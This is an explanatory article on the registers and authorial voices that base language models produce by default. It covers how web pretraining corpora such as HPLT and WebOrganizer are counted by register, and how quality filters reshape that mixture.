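# Registers and Voices in the Default Output of Base Language Models

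## What registers, voices and defaults are

A base language model is a neural network trained to predict text, with no later training as an assistant. Given the first words of a document, it writes a continuation. The continuation is always a particular kind of text, such as news copy, a recipe, an exam question or an argument between strangers on a forum. Linguists call these kinds of text registers. When the prompt doesn't specify a register, the registers a model produces and the sort of author it sounds like depend on the text it learned from. Researchers in corpus linguistics and machine learning have developed ways to measure both. The results are also relevant to chat assistants, because developers build them from base models.

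### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given any string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as this conditional distribution. To generate a passage, software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

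Pretraining sets those probabilities. The training procedure goes through a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web, and at each position adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the collection. A model that reached this point would produce each continuation of an opening as often as the training documents do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an idealised limit. Real base models fall short of it, and Kang and colleagues report that theirs sometimes strayed outside the domain of the conversation they were continuing.

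Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers usually give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The result is a tuned model. It normally receives prompts inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the Assistant's begins.

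Temperature, T, controls how closely the random draw follows the model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent end up at about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Low temperatures make rare outputs even rarer, so a researcher who samples at a low temperature may never see a register that the model gives a modest probability.

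### Register

A register is a variety of language that goes with a situation of use. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features common in its texts, and the function that connects the two. In their account, the grammar follows from the situation. Friends walking to a restaurant share a time and place and are talking to each other, so their conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions. These are scarce in news reports because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and has little reason to mention personal feelings.

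Registers differ mostly in how often they use the same linguistic features. News reports and conversations both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Researchers therefore count features over many texts, and Biber's multidimensional analysis also scores texts on scales built from features that occur together.

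*Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealanders' posts on Reddit and Twitter, describes the situation using a checklist from Biber and Conrad: participants, relations among them, channel, production circumstances, setting, communicative purpose and topic. Topic alone is a poor guide to register. Wikipedia articles cover all sorts of subjects but share one purpose, to present information objectively, and a forum thread, an encyclopedia entry and a sales page can all cover the same topic, such as wool.

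*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) ties dialect to people's social background (nation, region, class, ethnicity) and register to the context in which they produce language. People from any background can write a lab report, and two people writing in the same register can still differ in individual style. Biber and Conrad attribute these differences in style to aesthetic preference, whereas register features serve a function. They reserve "genre" for the conventions that shape a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Machine-learning papers often use "genre" or "format" where a linguist would say "register".

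Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model is a model of the variety of language its training corpus represents, even when nobody has worked out what that variety is. The variety is hard to identify for a web crawl. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) treats web pages as one large register but says its purpose is impossible to determine, since it includes forums, news, sales pages and government information. The same study calls register a continuum with somewhat arbitrary boundaries. Biber and Conrad likewise allow a register to be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of experimental medical papers. Any count of a model's registers therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the categories.

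### Stance and voice

Stance is the attitude, certainty and relation to the reader that a text expresses. *Styles of stance in English* (Biber, 1989) counted twelve kinds of stance marker, including certainty adverbs, hedges and possibility modals, in 500 spoken and written British texts. A cluster analysis then sorted the texts into six stance styles, one of them labelled "Faceless". *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge* (Hyland, 2008) uses a shorter list for research articles: hedges, boosters such as "definitely", attitude markers and self-mention. Hyland puts the ways a writer draws in the reader (questions, directives, an inclusive "we") in a separate category, engagement, but grants that stance and engagement overlap, and one word can express both.

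Voice is the kind of author a text implies. Matsuda (2011), in *Voice in Digital Discourse*, describes voice as "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible". A voice can belong to one person or to a whole category, such as politicians or scientists, and a mimic needs to use only a few characteristic features consistently. Voice includes the author's stance, role and point of view.

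One fact, that wool can absorb about 30 per cent of its own dry weight in moisture without feeling wet, shows the difference. As an encyclopedia entry:

> Wool is a hygroscopic fibre. It can absorb about 30 per cent of its dry weight in water vapour before it feels damp.

As a forum reply:

> Honestly, I'd just get wool. Pretty sure it soaks up something like 30% of its weight before you even notice, and mine were fine after a whole day of rain.

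As an advertisement:

> Stay comfortable whatever the forecast. Our luxuriously soft merino drinks in up to 30% of its weight in moisture, so you never feel a thing.

The entry has no "I", no "you" and no opinion. The forum reply hedges ("pretty sure"), mentions its author and bases its claim on a day in the rain. The advertisement expresses no doubt and persuades with adjectives. Counts of real web text give some support to this contrast between the reply and the advertisement. *Lexis and grammar as complementary discourse systems for expressing stance and evaluation* finds that opinion blogs and reviews use grammatical stance devices more than most web registers, while product descriptions use them considerably less and rely on evaluative vocabulary. Register and voice can also vary separately. A retired textile chemist and a teenage hiker could both answer the forum question in the same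 register but in clearly different voices.

### A distribution over voices

Training documents seldom come with labels for any of this. The model sees the words, and whatever it picks up about authors and situations it has to get from them. Kang and colleagues write the resulting prediction as a mixture:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here c is the context, u is the continuation, and z is what the context leaves unstated about the author. Kang and colleagues use z for a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, but it can also include the situation in which the author is writing. Given the context, each possible author has a weight, p(z|c), and would write the continuation u with probability p(u|c,z). The prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities. Sampling from it amounts to choosing an author according to the weights and then writing as that author would.

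In an invented corpus with only three types of author, forum replies make up 50 per cent of the documents, advertisements 30 per cent and encyclopedia entries 20 per cent. One forum reply in 500 opens with "Honestly, I'd", compared with one advertisement in 5,000 and one encyclopedia entry in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each type given some context is proportional to its share of the corpus times the probability that it would produce that context. For this opening, the products are 0.001, 0.00006 and 0.000002. Dividing each by their sum gives a 94 per cent probability that the text is a forum reply, up from 50 per cent before those two words.

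"Wool is" reveals much less about the type of text, although it names the topic. Suppose 4 in 10,000 encyclopedia entries open that way, compared with 2 in 10,000 advertisements and 1 in 10,000 forum replies. All three types remain plausible, with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Suppose also that "hygroscopic" comes next in 2 per cent of such entries, 0.05 per cent of the advertisements and 0.01 per cent of the forum replies. The mixture then gives the word a probability of about 0.42 × 0.02 + 0.32 × 0.0005 + 0.26 × 0.0001, or 0.9 per cent. The software is unlikely to draw the word, but if it does, the text is almost certainly an encyclopedia entry.

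| Author type | Share of documents | After "Honestly, I'd" | After "Wool is" | After "Wool is hygroscopic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 20% | 0.2% | 42% | 98% |
| Forum | 50% | 94% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Advertisement | 30% | 5.6% | 32% | 1.8% |

Andreas tried something similar on a small neural network. The corpus was an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Nothing in the data identified the author. Of the articles the trained network generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author and 36 per cent only with an O-type. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author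 type 98 per cent of the time. Setting the initial state to the average for A-type articles made the network produce A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. Neither set of beliefs could be attributed to the network as a whole, because its articles contradicted each other from one sample to the next. Andreas adds that no particular speaker is fixed at the start, and that each sampled token adds information about the speaker, as "hygroscopic" does above.

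Before the integral was applied to personas, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with a hidden "concept" in place of the author, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They proved that, when the concepts are distinct enough, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of examples. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that documents are generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models. For real models, the result therefore suggests that a longer context narrows down the author, but it doesn't predict how quickly.

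A base model therefore has a distribution over voices, and the question is whether the probability is spread across many voices or concentrated in a few.

### Three meanings of "default"

Researchers use "default" for at least three things. One is what a model writes after an empty prompt, which contains only the marker that starts a document. Without context, the weights p(z|c) reduce to p(z), the shares the model has learned from the training data. These should be shares of documents rather than tokens, since every document has exactly one beginning. Very few samples may therefore begin like novels, even if novels supply a large part of the training tokens.

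The second kind of default is what a model writes after a vague prompt. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) sampled tuned models at temperature 1.0, without a chat template, from 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and "This article presents,". These openings still affect register, because "This article presents," makes a forum reply less likely, just as "Honestly, I'd" makes an encyclopedia entry less likely. A default of this kind is therefore an average over the openings the researcher picked, and Kwon and Zou sensibly spread theirs over six styles, one of them bare punctuation. When they put the same openings inside a chat template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted, so the template is itself strong context.

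Ordinary use also narrows the context. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) suggests that people mostly ask for explanations, so models in use draw on the explanatory part of their training text. Mahapatra also suggests that once a model has started a heading or a numbered list, it keeps writing in a structured style. This account fits the mixture formula reasonably well, but it is still only a proposed mechanism.

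In its third sense, the default is the register a model drifts towards after a prompt has set a clear one. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes expository text that turned promotional midway, with lines such as "This is where our team comes in!". The model was unusual in that it predicts points in a continuous space instead of tokens. Between three and five samples in ten drifted, but none did when that space was trained together with the rest of the model, so the drift came more from the design than from the corpus. Tuned chat models drift too. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic grew less adversarial over a long conversation, especially DeepSeek and GPT, and models told to be cold grew warmer. Comparison with each model's uninstructed conversations showed that they were moving towards their usual manner.

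The mixture view makes drift somewhat surprising. Every sentence written in a register is further evidence for that register, so a perfect predictor would change register only as the training documents do, such as when a blog post ends in a sales pitch. Any drift beyond that needs another explanation. The three defaults also need not agree. For example, a model could open most of its unprompted samples as forum posts and still drift towards advertising whenever it writes at length.

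### Register and disposition

A persona is the set of traits, values and style that stays constant across the texts of one speaker, real or simulated. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends and still have a single persona. The person changes register with the situation but keeps the same values. The Assistant is the persona that post-training gives a chat model. Marks and colleagues, in their Persona Selection Model, describe it as a refined version of characters the model had already learned to simulate. A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model chooses, asserts or refuses, whatever words it uses.

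Post-training clearly changes how a model writes. It is harder to establish whether it also changes the model's dispositions, because registers differ in content as well as manner. Reference works often list a product's drawbacks, for example, but advertisements seldom do. If a tuned model mentions drawbacks more often than its base model did, it may have become more candid, or it may only be writing more like a reference work. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the models in the same register, checking whether the base model mentions drawbacks when it writes a reference work and whether the tuned model still mentions them when it writes an advertisement. In the formula, z contains both a situation and a speaker, and post-training could change the weights on either. Kang and colleagues hold that it mainly fixes the speaker, so that the personality part of z largely stops depending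 on the context while the goals still depend on it. If they are right, the Assistant's tendencies should carry over from one register to another.

Context alone can greatly change what a model asserts, without any retraining. Andreas reviews a test made up of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is false. Under a standard prompt, roughly 38 per cent of the model's answers were truthful. The share rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought them over carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The professor prompt also included a stated intention to be truthful, so it changed the speaker's purpose as well as the manner, and the result cannot show the effect of register by itself. Still, a twenty-point gap in truthfulness between a tuned model and its base under a bare prompt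 would not by itself be grounds for attributing the gap to a new disposition.

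## Counting the registers in a pretraining corpus

Before a base model has any context, the weight it gives each kind of author comes from its training documents, so counting those documents by register is an obvious way to predict its defaults. There are far too many to read. For example, the English part of HPLT v2, an open web corpus described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025), has about 4.4 billion documents after cleaning. Researchers therefore choose a set of categories, label a sample of pages, train a small classifier to reproduce the labels and run it over the whole corpus. This gives them the register mixture, the share of each register by tokens or by documents.

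Corpus linguists and language-model developers have each counted the English web with categories of their own, and the two pictures look quite different.

### The CORE scheme

Linguists built the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) to cover every register on the searchable web instead of a few picked in advance. *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti et al., 2024) describes their method. The linguists searched Google for very common three-word sequences and collected about 48,000 pages. Four crowd workers sorted each page with a decision tree, and a label counted only if at least two of them chose it. At least three of the four agreed on 69 per cent of the pages.

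Henriksson and colleagues use a simplified version with 25 labels, nine for main registers and 16 for subregisters. The main register "narrative" includes news reports, sports reports and narrative blogs. "Informational description" includes encyclopedia articles, research articles, legal terms and a broad subregister called "description of a thing or person". A page that fits a main register but none of its subregisters gets only the main label.

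A page can also have several labels. One Swedish page in the collection is both a narrative blog and a recipe, because it starts with what the author ate before going berry-picking and ends with ingredients and instructions for scrambled eggs. Other pages mix storytelling and opinion throughout. These hybrids make up as much as a quarter of web documents.

### How reliable the labels are

To label pages in bulk, Henriksson and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual language model with 561 million parameters, on hand-labelled pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. The resulting classifier processes only the first 512 tokens of a page, and the median English page in the collection has around 800. If a blog post turns into a sales pitch near the end, the classifier may label it only as a blog post.

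The classifier gives each label a probability, and a page gets every label whose probability is above a threshold. Burchell and colleagues use a threshold of 0.4 for English. A page with a probability of 0.45 for narrative and 0.42 for opinion is therefore a hybrid, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would have no label.

Henriksson and colleagues score the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the labels it assigns are correct) and recall (how many of the correct labels it assigns). The average over the five languages was 77 per cent, with English lowest at 72. None of the alternatives they tried had a better average, even one built on a model with 47 billion parameters. They attribute this limit to the ambiguity of web pages, and it supports their explanation that annotators who labelled the same Finnish, French or Swedish pages agreed only 78 to 84 per cent of the time.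 They also report that F1 rises above 90 per cent once they remove pages with uncertain labels. This is weaker evidence, because the software finds those pages by looking for strong disagreement between a trained model and the human label, and removing a model's likely mistakes is bound to raise its score.

Classification errors of this size distort the estimated shares of small registers the most. Suppose a register makes up 2 per cent of pages, and a classifier finds 80 per cent of them but also mislabels 2 per cent of all other pages as belonging to it. The reported share is 0.8 × 2 + 0.02 × 98, or about 3.6 per cent, nearly double the true share. With the same error rates, a register that makes up 25 per cent of pages is reported as 21.5 per cent.

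Some registers are also easy to confuse. Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, trained a classifier on the English CORE pages alone and applied it to other languages. Of the Finnish pages that people had labelled "informational persuasion", the register that includes sales copy, the classifier labelled 12 per cent correctly and 53 per cent as informational description. It often made the same mistake in French and Swedish. One likely reason is that persuasion accounts for under 3 per cent of the English pages, compared with 17 to 24 per cent in the other three languages. Henriksson and colleagues point out that web crawls contain more commercial pages than Google searches return. Their classifier was also trained on sales pages in the other languages, which should help, but it could still mistake some English sales copy for description.

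### HPLT v2 by register

Burchell and colleagues extracted HPLT v2 from 4.5 petabytes of web crawls. Most of the raw data came from the Internet Archive, but Common Crawl supplied about 60 per cent of the final text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) then counted the English tokens in each register so they could train models on one register at a time. They used the version of the corpus from before its final cleaning, in case the cleaning removed more of some registers than others.

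The table below gives their totals, together with percentages from Burchell and colleagues that appear to be shares of documents. The document column covers only documents with a single main label, which leaves out the 23.6 per cent with several labels and the 2.5 per cent with none.

| Main register | Typical texts | Tokens (billions) | Share of the nine totals | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
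| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24% | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19% | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 15% | 10.8% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 15% | 5.4% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 11% | 6.5% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 11% | 3.3% |
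| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 4% | 1.8% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The token shares are rough because the nine totals don't divide the corpus cleanly. Informational description, a main register, has 695 billion tokens, but its subregister "description of a thing or person" has 781 billion. This could happen if the main totals exclude hybrids and the subregister total includes them. Myntti and colleagues do list pages that are both how-to and informational description separately, with 70 billion tokens. Whatever the cause, adding the subregisters to the main registers counts some text twice.

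The figure for machine translation is the least reliable. The English CORE pages have no machine-translation label, so the classifier learned it from other languages, and its accuracy can't be checked on the English test pages. If a tenth of the corpus were machine-translated, that would strongly affect how a base model sounds, so the figure needs to be checked by hand before anyone relies on it.

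*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger successor, with 16 trillion English tokens, crawls up to 2025 and a retrained register classifier. In a random sample of its English documents, 33 per cent were descriptions of a thing or person. English is unusual in this, as the most common register in most of the languages is narrative, mainly news, which makes up 84 per cent of the Nepali documents. In Czech, French and German, persuasion is the most common at 31 to 37 per cent, followed by narrative at 25 to 27 per cent. A base model's defaults could therefore differ considerably from one language to another.

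Duplicates affect the count as well. In HPLT v2, narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles were the most frequent subregisters across languages. For version 3.0, the team removed near-duplicates across all crawls instead of within each crawl, and news reports and sales descriptions became the most frequent. Oepen and colleagues think the new method is the likely cause, since the same Wikipedia pages appear in many crawls. They kept the older method for English because the new one requires more computation, so the English shares may still include many repeats.

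Register labels also miss some of what is on a page. People who inspected a sample of the English documents found leftover menus, cut-off text and similar debris in roughly a third of them (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 43 per cent). A base model learns to predict this material along with everything else.

### WebOrganizer's 24 formats

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, designed categories to help developers choose training data. Their tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Format covers a page's style, intent and venue, so it is close to register. The researchers reviewed existing web directories and the most common site addresses, then wrote a definition for each category. They used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large tuned model, to sort sample pages by these definitions, and revised the definitions after reading its answers.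 For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model's choice between the two was often uncertain.

Running a model with 405 billion parameters on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate it. To label a page, they gave the large model the web address, the text, the definitions in random order and five worked examples, then recorded the probability it assigned to each of the 24 answers. They trained the classifier first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by the large one.

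The small classifier agrees with the large model on the format of 91.8 per cent of pages, and on 80.5 per cent for the format it handles worst. These figures cover only the pages on which the large model was at least 75 per cent confident, about 79 per cent of the total. They also measure agreement with another model rather than with people. WebOrganizer may therefore be no more accurate than the CORE classifier, which was tested against human labels and on ambiguous pages too.

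Wettig and colleagues applied the classifier to 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They first removed duplicates and obvious junk but did not apply a quality filter, which would have changed the shares. Personal blogs made up the largest share, with 22.9 per cent of tokens, about twice the 11.5 per cent for product pages. News articles made up 9.0 per cent, comment sections 8.3 per cent, and content listings such as search results and catalogues 7.9 per cent. Knowledge articles, which include Wikipedia, made up only 3.6 per cent, and academic writing 2.7 per cent.

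It would have been easier to let an algorithm find the categories, and Wettig and colleagues tried this too. They converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar documents close together, and used k-means clustering to sort the embeddings into 24 groups. They then compared the clusters C with the formats F using normalised mutual information:

NMI(C;F) = 2 I(C;F) / (H(C) + H(F))

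H is the uncertainty about which cluster or format a random document belongs to, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The clusters scored 0.46 against the topics but only 0.13 against the formats, and using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more than 0.03. Since topics and formats already score about 0.10 against each other, the clusters may provide little information about format beyond what the topic provides.

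This is probably because developers train embedding models largely for search, where a question and a page that answers it should be close together even if their styles differ. An encyclopedia entry, a forum reply and an advertisement about wool would probably all fall in the same cluster. An automatic clustering of a corpus can therefore look thorough but show almost nothing about its registers.

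### Why the two pictures differ

The two counts agree closely on some registers, even though the corpora have different crawls, categories and classifiers. How-to texts make up about 4 per cent of HPLT's tokens, and tutorials make up 3.6 per cent of WebOrganizer's. Interactive discussion is 11 per cent of HPLT, while comment sections and question-and-answer forums together are 9.1 per cent of WebOrganizer. Informational persuasion is 15 per cent of HPLT, and product pages and spam together are 13.7 per cent of WebOrganizer. Some of this agreement could be luck. HPLT's text extraction also leaves out comment sections, so its discussion total probably consists mostly of forum pages.

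The biggest differences are in description and blogs. Informational description is the largest register in HPLT v2, with 24 per cent of tokens, while WebOrganizer's knowledge articles and academic writing together have 6.3 per cent. Personal blogs are the largest format in WebOrganizer, but CORE has no main register for them. CORE sorts pages mainly by purpose, whereas WebOrganizer gives more weight to where a page appeared and who published it. A personal blog can tell a story, argue, give advice or preach, and CORE gives each of these a different label. Informational description includes almost any page that describes something, such as a company's page about itself, legal terms or a fan's page about a band.

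The 24 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the corpus reads like an encyclopedia. WebOrganizer's figure is probably closer, because WebOrganizer defines knowledge articles as neutral in style and published by a moderated or reputable source. But it assigns each page exactly one format. The Swedish breakfast page would have to be labelled either a personal blog or a tutorial, so the format shares don't show the mixing that CORE records.

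### Tokens and documents

Both sets of headline figures count tokens, whereas a model's output after an empty prompt should follow the shares of documents. Converting between them requires the average length of a document in each register. If register r has a share t_r of the tokens and its documents average L_r tokens, its share of the documents is

d_r = (t_r / L_r) / Σ_s (t_s / L_s)

where the sum runs over all registers s. Suppose a corpus has 800 billion tokens of essays, which average 2,000 tokens each, and 400 billion tokens of product pages, which average 500. It then contains 400 million essays and 800 million product pages. The product pages have half the tokens of the essays but twice as many documents, because each one is a quarter as long. A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would open two out of three unprompted samples as product pages. If every sample ran to its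 natural end, two-thirds of all the tokens it wrote would still belong to essays.

Document length varies widely between registers in real corpora. In the hand-labelled English CORE pages that Repo and colleagues describe, lyrical texts make up 1.32 per cent of documents and average 468 words, while spoken texts make up 1.21 per cent and average 2,047 words. The spoken texts therefore contain about four times as many words in total. There are more than twice as many narrative pages as opinion pages, but only about one and a half times as many words of narrative.

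Document length may also explain part of the gap between the last two columns of the HPLT table. Opinion has 15 per cent of the tokens but only 5.4 per cent of the documents, and opinion pages are longer than average in CORE too. But the document column leaves out hybrids and may refer to a different version of the corpus, so dividing one column by the other would not give reliable lengths.

The 22.9 per cent figure for personal blogs is also a share of tokens, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would open an unprompted sample as a blog post. Product pages probably tend to be shorter than blog posts. If so, they would be closer to blogs in their share of documents than in their share of tokens.

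### Who wrote the pages

CORE offers only indirect evidence about who wrote the text. Private individuals presumably wrote most of the discussion and much of the opinion, and sellers most of the persuasion. Both journalists and bloggers wrote narrative, although news reports alone account for 404 billion tokens. Almost anyone could have written the informational description.

WebOrganizer's formats are more useful here because many of their definitions mention the author or publisher. Wettig and colleagues don't group the formats by author, but adding up their shares gives a rough picture:

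| Probable author | Formats | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | Personal blogs, comment sections, user reviews, personal "about" pages, question-and-answer forums | 35% |
| Companies and other organisations | Product pages, organisational news, spam and advertisements, organisational "about" pages, customer support, legal notices | 20% |
| Journalists and other professional writers | News articles, nonfiction writing | 16% |
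| Scholars and reference works | Knowledge articles, academic writing | 6% |
| Mixed or unclear | Content listings, tutorials, listicles, transcripts, structured data, creative writing and others | 23% |

If a base model reproduced these shares, at least a third of the text it wrote without instructions would sound like a private individual, often writing in the first person and giving opinions. About a fifth would sound like an organisation, usually one selling something. The impersonal voice of a reference work or research paper would be fairly rare.

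The classifier uses only a page's text and address, though, so it would label a marketing employee who writes in the style of a personal blog as a private individual. This hardly matters for predicting a model's voice, since the model learns from the same words. It matters more for claims about which people the training data represents, because neither taxonomy records an author's country, age or occupation. Wettig and colleagues mention a more direct approach, *AboutMe* by Lucy and colleagues (2024), which uses website creators' descriptions of themselves to study topics, regions and occupations. *AboutMe* can only cover sites whose creators describe themselves, which many forum posters and copywriters never do.

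## How filtering, remixing and machine-written text change the mixture

The register counts so far describe web text after little more than cleaning and the removal of duplicates. Before training a model, developers usually also score the pages and discard most of them, change the proportions of what remains, and add text written by other language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a process that started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filtering out spam, non-English text and pages of unsuitable length left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion of these, about one in eighty of the original documents.

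### Two quality filters

Most of the selection after cleaning depends on a quality filter, a classifier that scores each page as training text. Wettig and colleagues compared two common ones. For FineWeb-Edu, the large tuned model Llama-3-70B rated sample pages for educational value, and a classifier with 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the ratings. DCLM-fasttext is a much simpler classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words to distinguish a reference collection from ordinary web text.

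Wettig and colleagues applied each filter to their corpus of 200 billion tokens, kept the highest-scoring 30 billion or so, and counted the formats again. The table gives shares of tokens.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
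| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Both filters remove most of the sales copy, but they have opposite effects on the share of text by private individuals. If we group all 24 formats by probable author, as before, private individuals account for 35 per cent of the unfiltered tokens. Their share falls to 22 per cent with FineWeb-Edu and rises to 43 per cent with DCLM-fasttext. The share from scholars and reference works rises from 6 per cent to 25 per cent with FineWeb-Edu and to 12 per cent with DCLM-fasttext. Two base models trained on "high-quality" web text could therefore have quite different default voices, closer to a textbook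 in one case and a chatty forum post in the other.

The forum voice makes sense given the reference collection. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, says the collection combines machine-generated instructions from OpenHermes 2.5 with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues describe it as mostly conversations with GPT-4. A page scores well if its wording resembles a chatbot's answer or a popular forum explanation. The forum posts may be why comment sections gain so much. The chatbot answers could, more subtly, lead the filter to favor people who already write somewhat like an assistant, explaining things patiently to someone who asked. A base model might then sound like an assistant before any post-training, even if people wrote every page it trained on. Nobody has yet isolated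 this effect, but the filter is widely used. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another pretraining corpus, combines it with a second classifier, and the Olmo 3 developers trained their own version, adding chatbot conversations from UltraChat and WildChat to the examples of good text.

### What the filters reward

A filter can improve a model by changing the mixture of registers and topics, or by choosing better pages within each register and topic. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues measured the combined topic and format shares of the filtered text, then drew random pages from the unfiltered corpus in the same shares. A model with about a billion parameters averaged 51.6 per cent on nine benchmarks when trained on unfiltered text and 54.2 per cent when trained on text filtered with FineWeb-Edu. Training on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave 53.8 per cent, or 84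 per cent of the gain. For DCLM-fasttext, whose full gain was larger, the mixture alone reproduced only 35 per cent. Matching format shares but not topic shares reproduced 33 per cent of the gain for FineWeb-Edu and 16 per cent for DCLM-fasttext.

The 84 per cent figure suggests that the change of mixture may explain most of FineWeb-Edu's effect on benchmark scores, but the change explains less than a third of the shift away from ordinary web text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus, Wettig and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 12.9 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's mixture and 14.7 for the one trained on pages the filter had chosen. The blog posts that pass the filter are probably unusual ones, which a table of format shares can't show.

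Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style affects a page's educational score. They had a tuned model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. FineWeb-Edu's average score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters gave slightly larger increases. The average rose in all 26 subject areas. With a cut-off of 3, each filter would have rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages. Rewriting also tidies up broken text, so some of the increase may come from cleaning rather than register. Even so, it is hard to see how the pages became more educational without any new information.

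The ratings used to train the classifiers are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as the large model, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the sample consisted of pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages could be smaller.

Formatting may also affect which text is selected. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that selecting well-organised text also favours markdown, the notation for headings and bullet points on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. This is plausible, but Freeburg does not measure how much markdown the filtered corpora contain.

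### Whose language counts as high quality

Filters that score pages by style can also favor writers from some backgrounds over others. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines African American Language in pretraining corpora and evaluates 16 automatic filters. Some compare a page with sources the developers consider good, some measure how predictable its wording is to a simple statistical model, and others use a large language model to rate the page. Any of them could give low scores to a dialect that is rare in the reference text, even without a rule about dialect. *AboutMe*, the study of website creators' self-descriptions, measured how filters amplify or suppress text by topic, region and occupation.

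Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu reduces pages on social life from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent of tokens, and pages on sport and fitness from 7.3 to 1.5 per cent. People who write mainly about their friends or about sport therefore have less influence on a model trained on it, however well they write.

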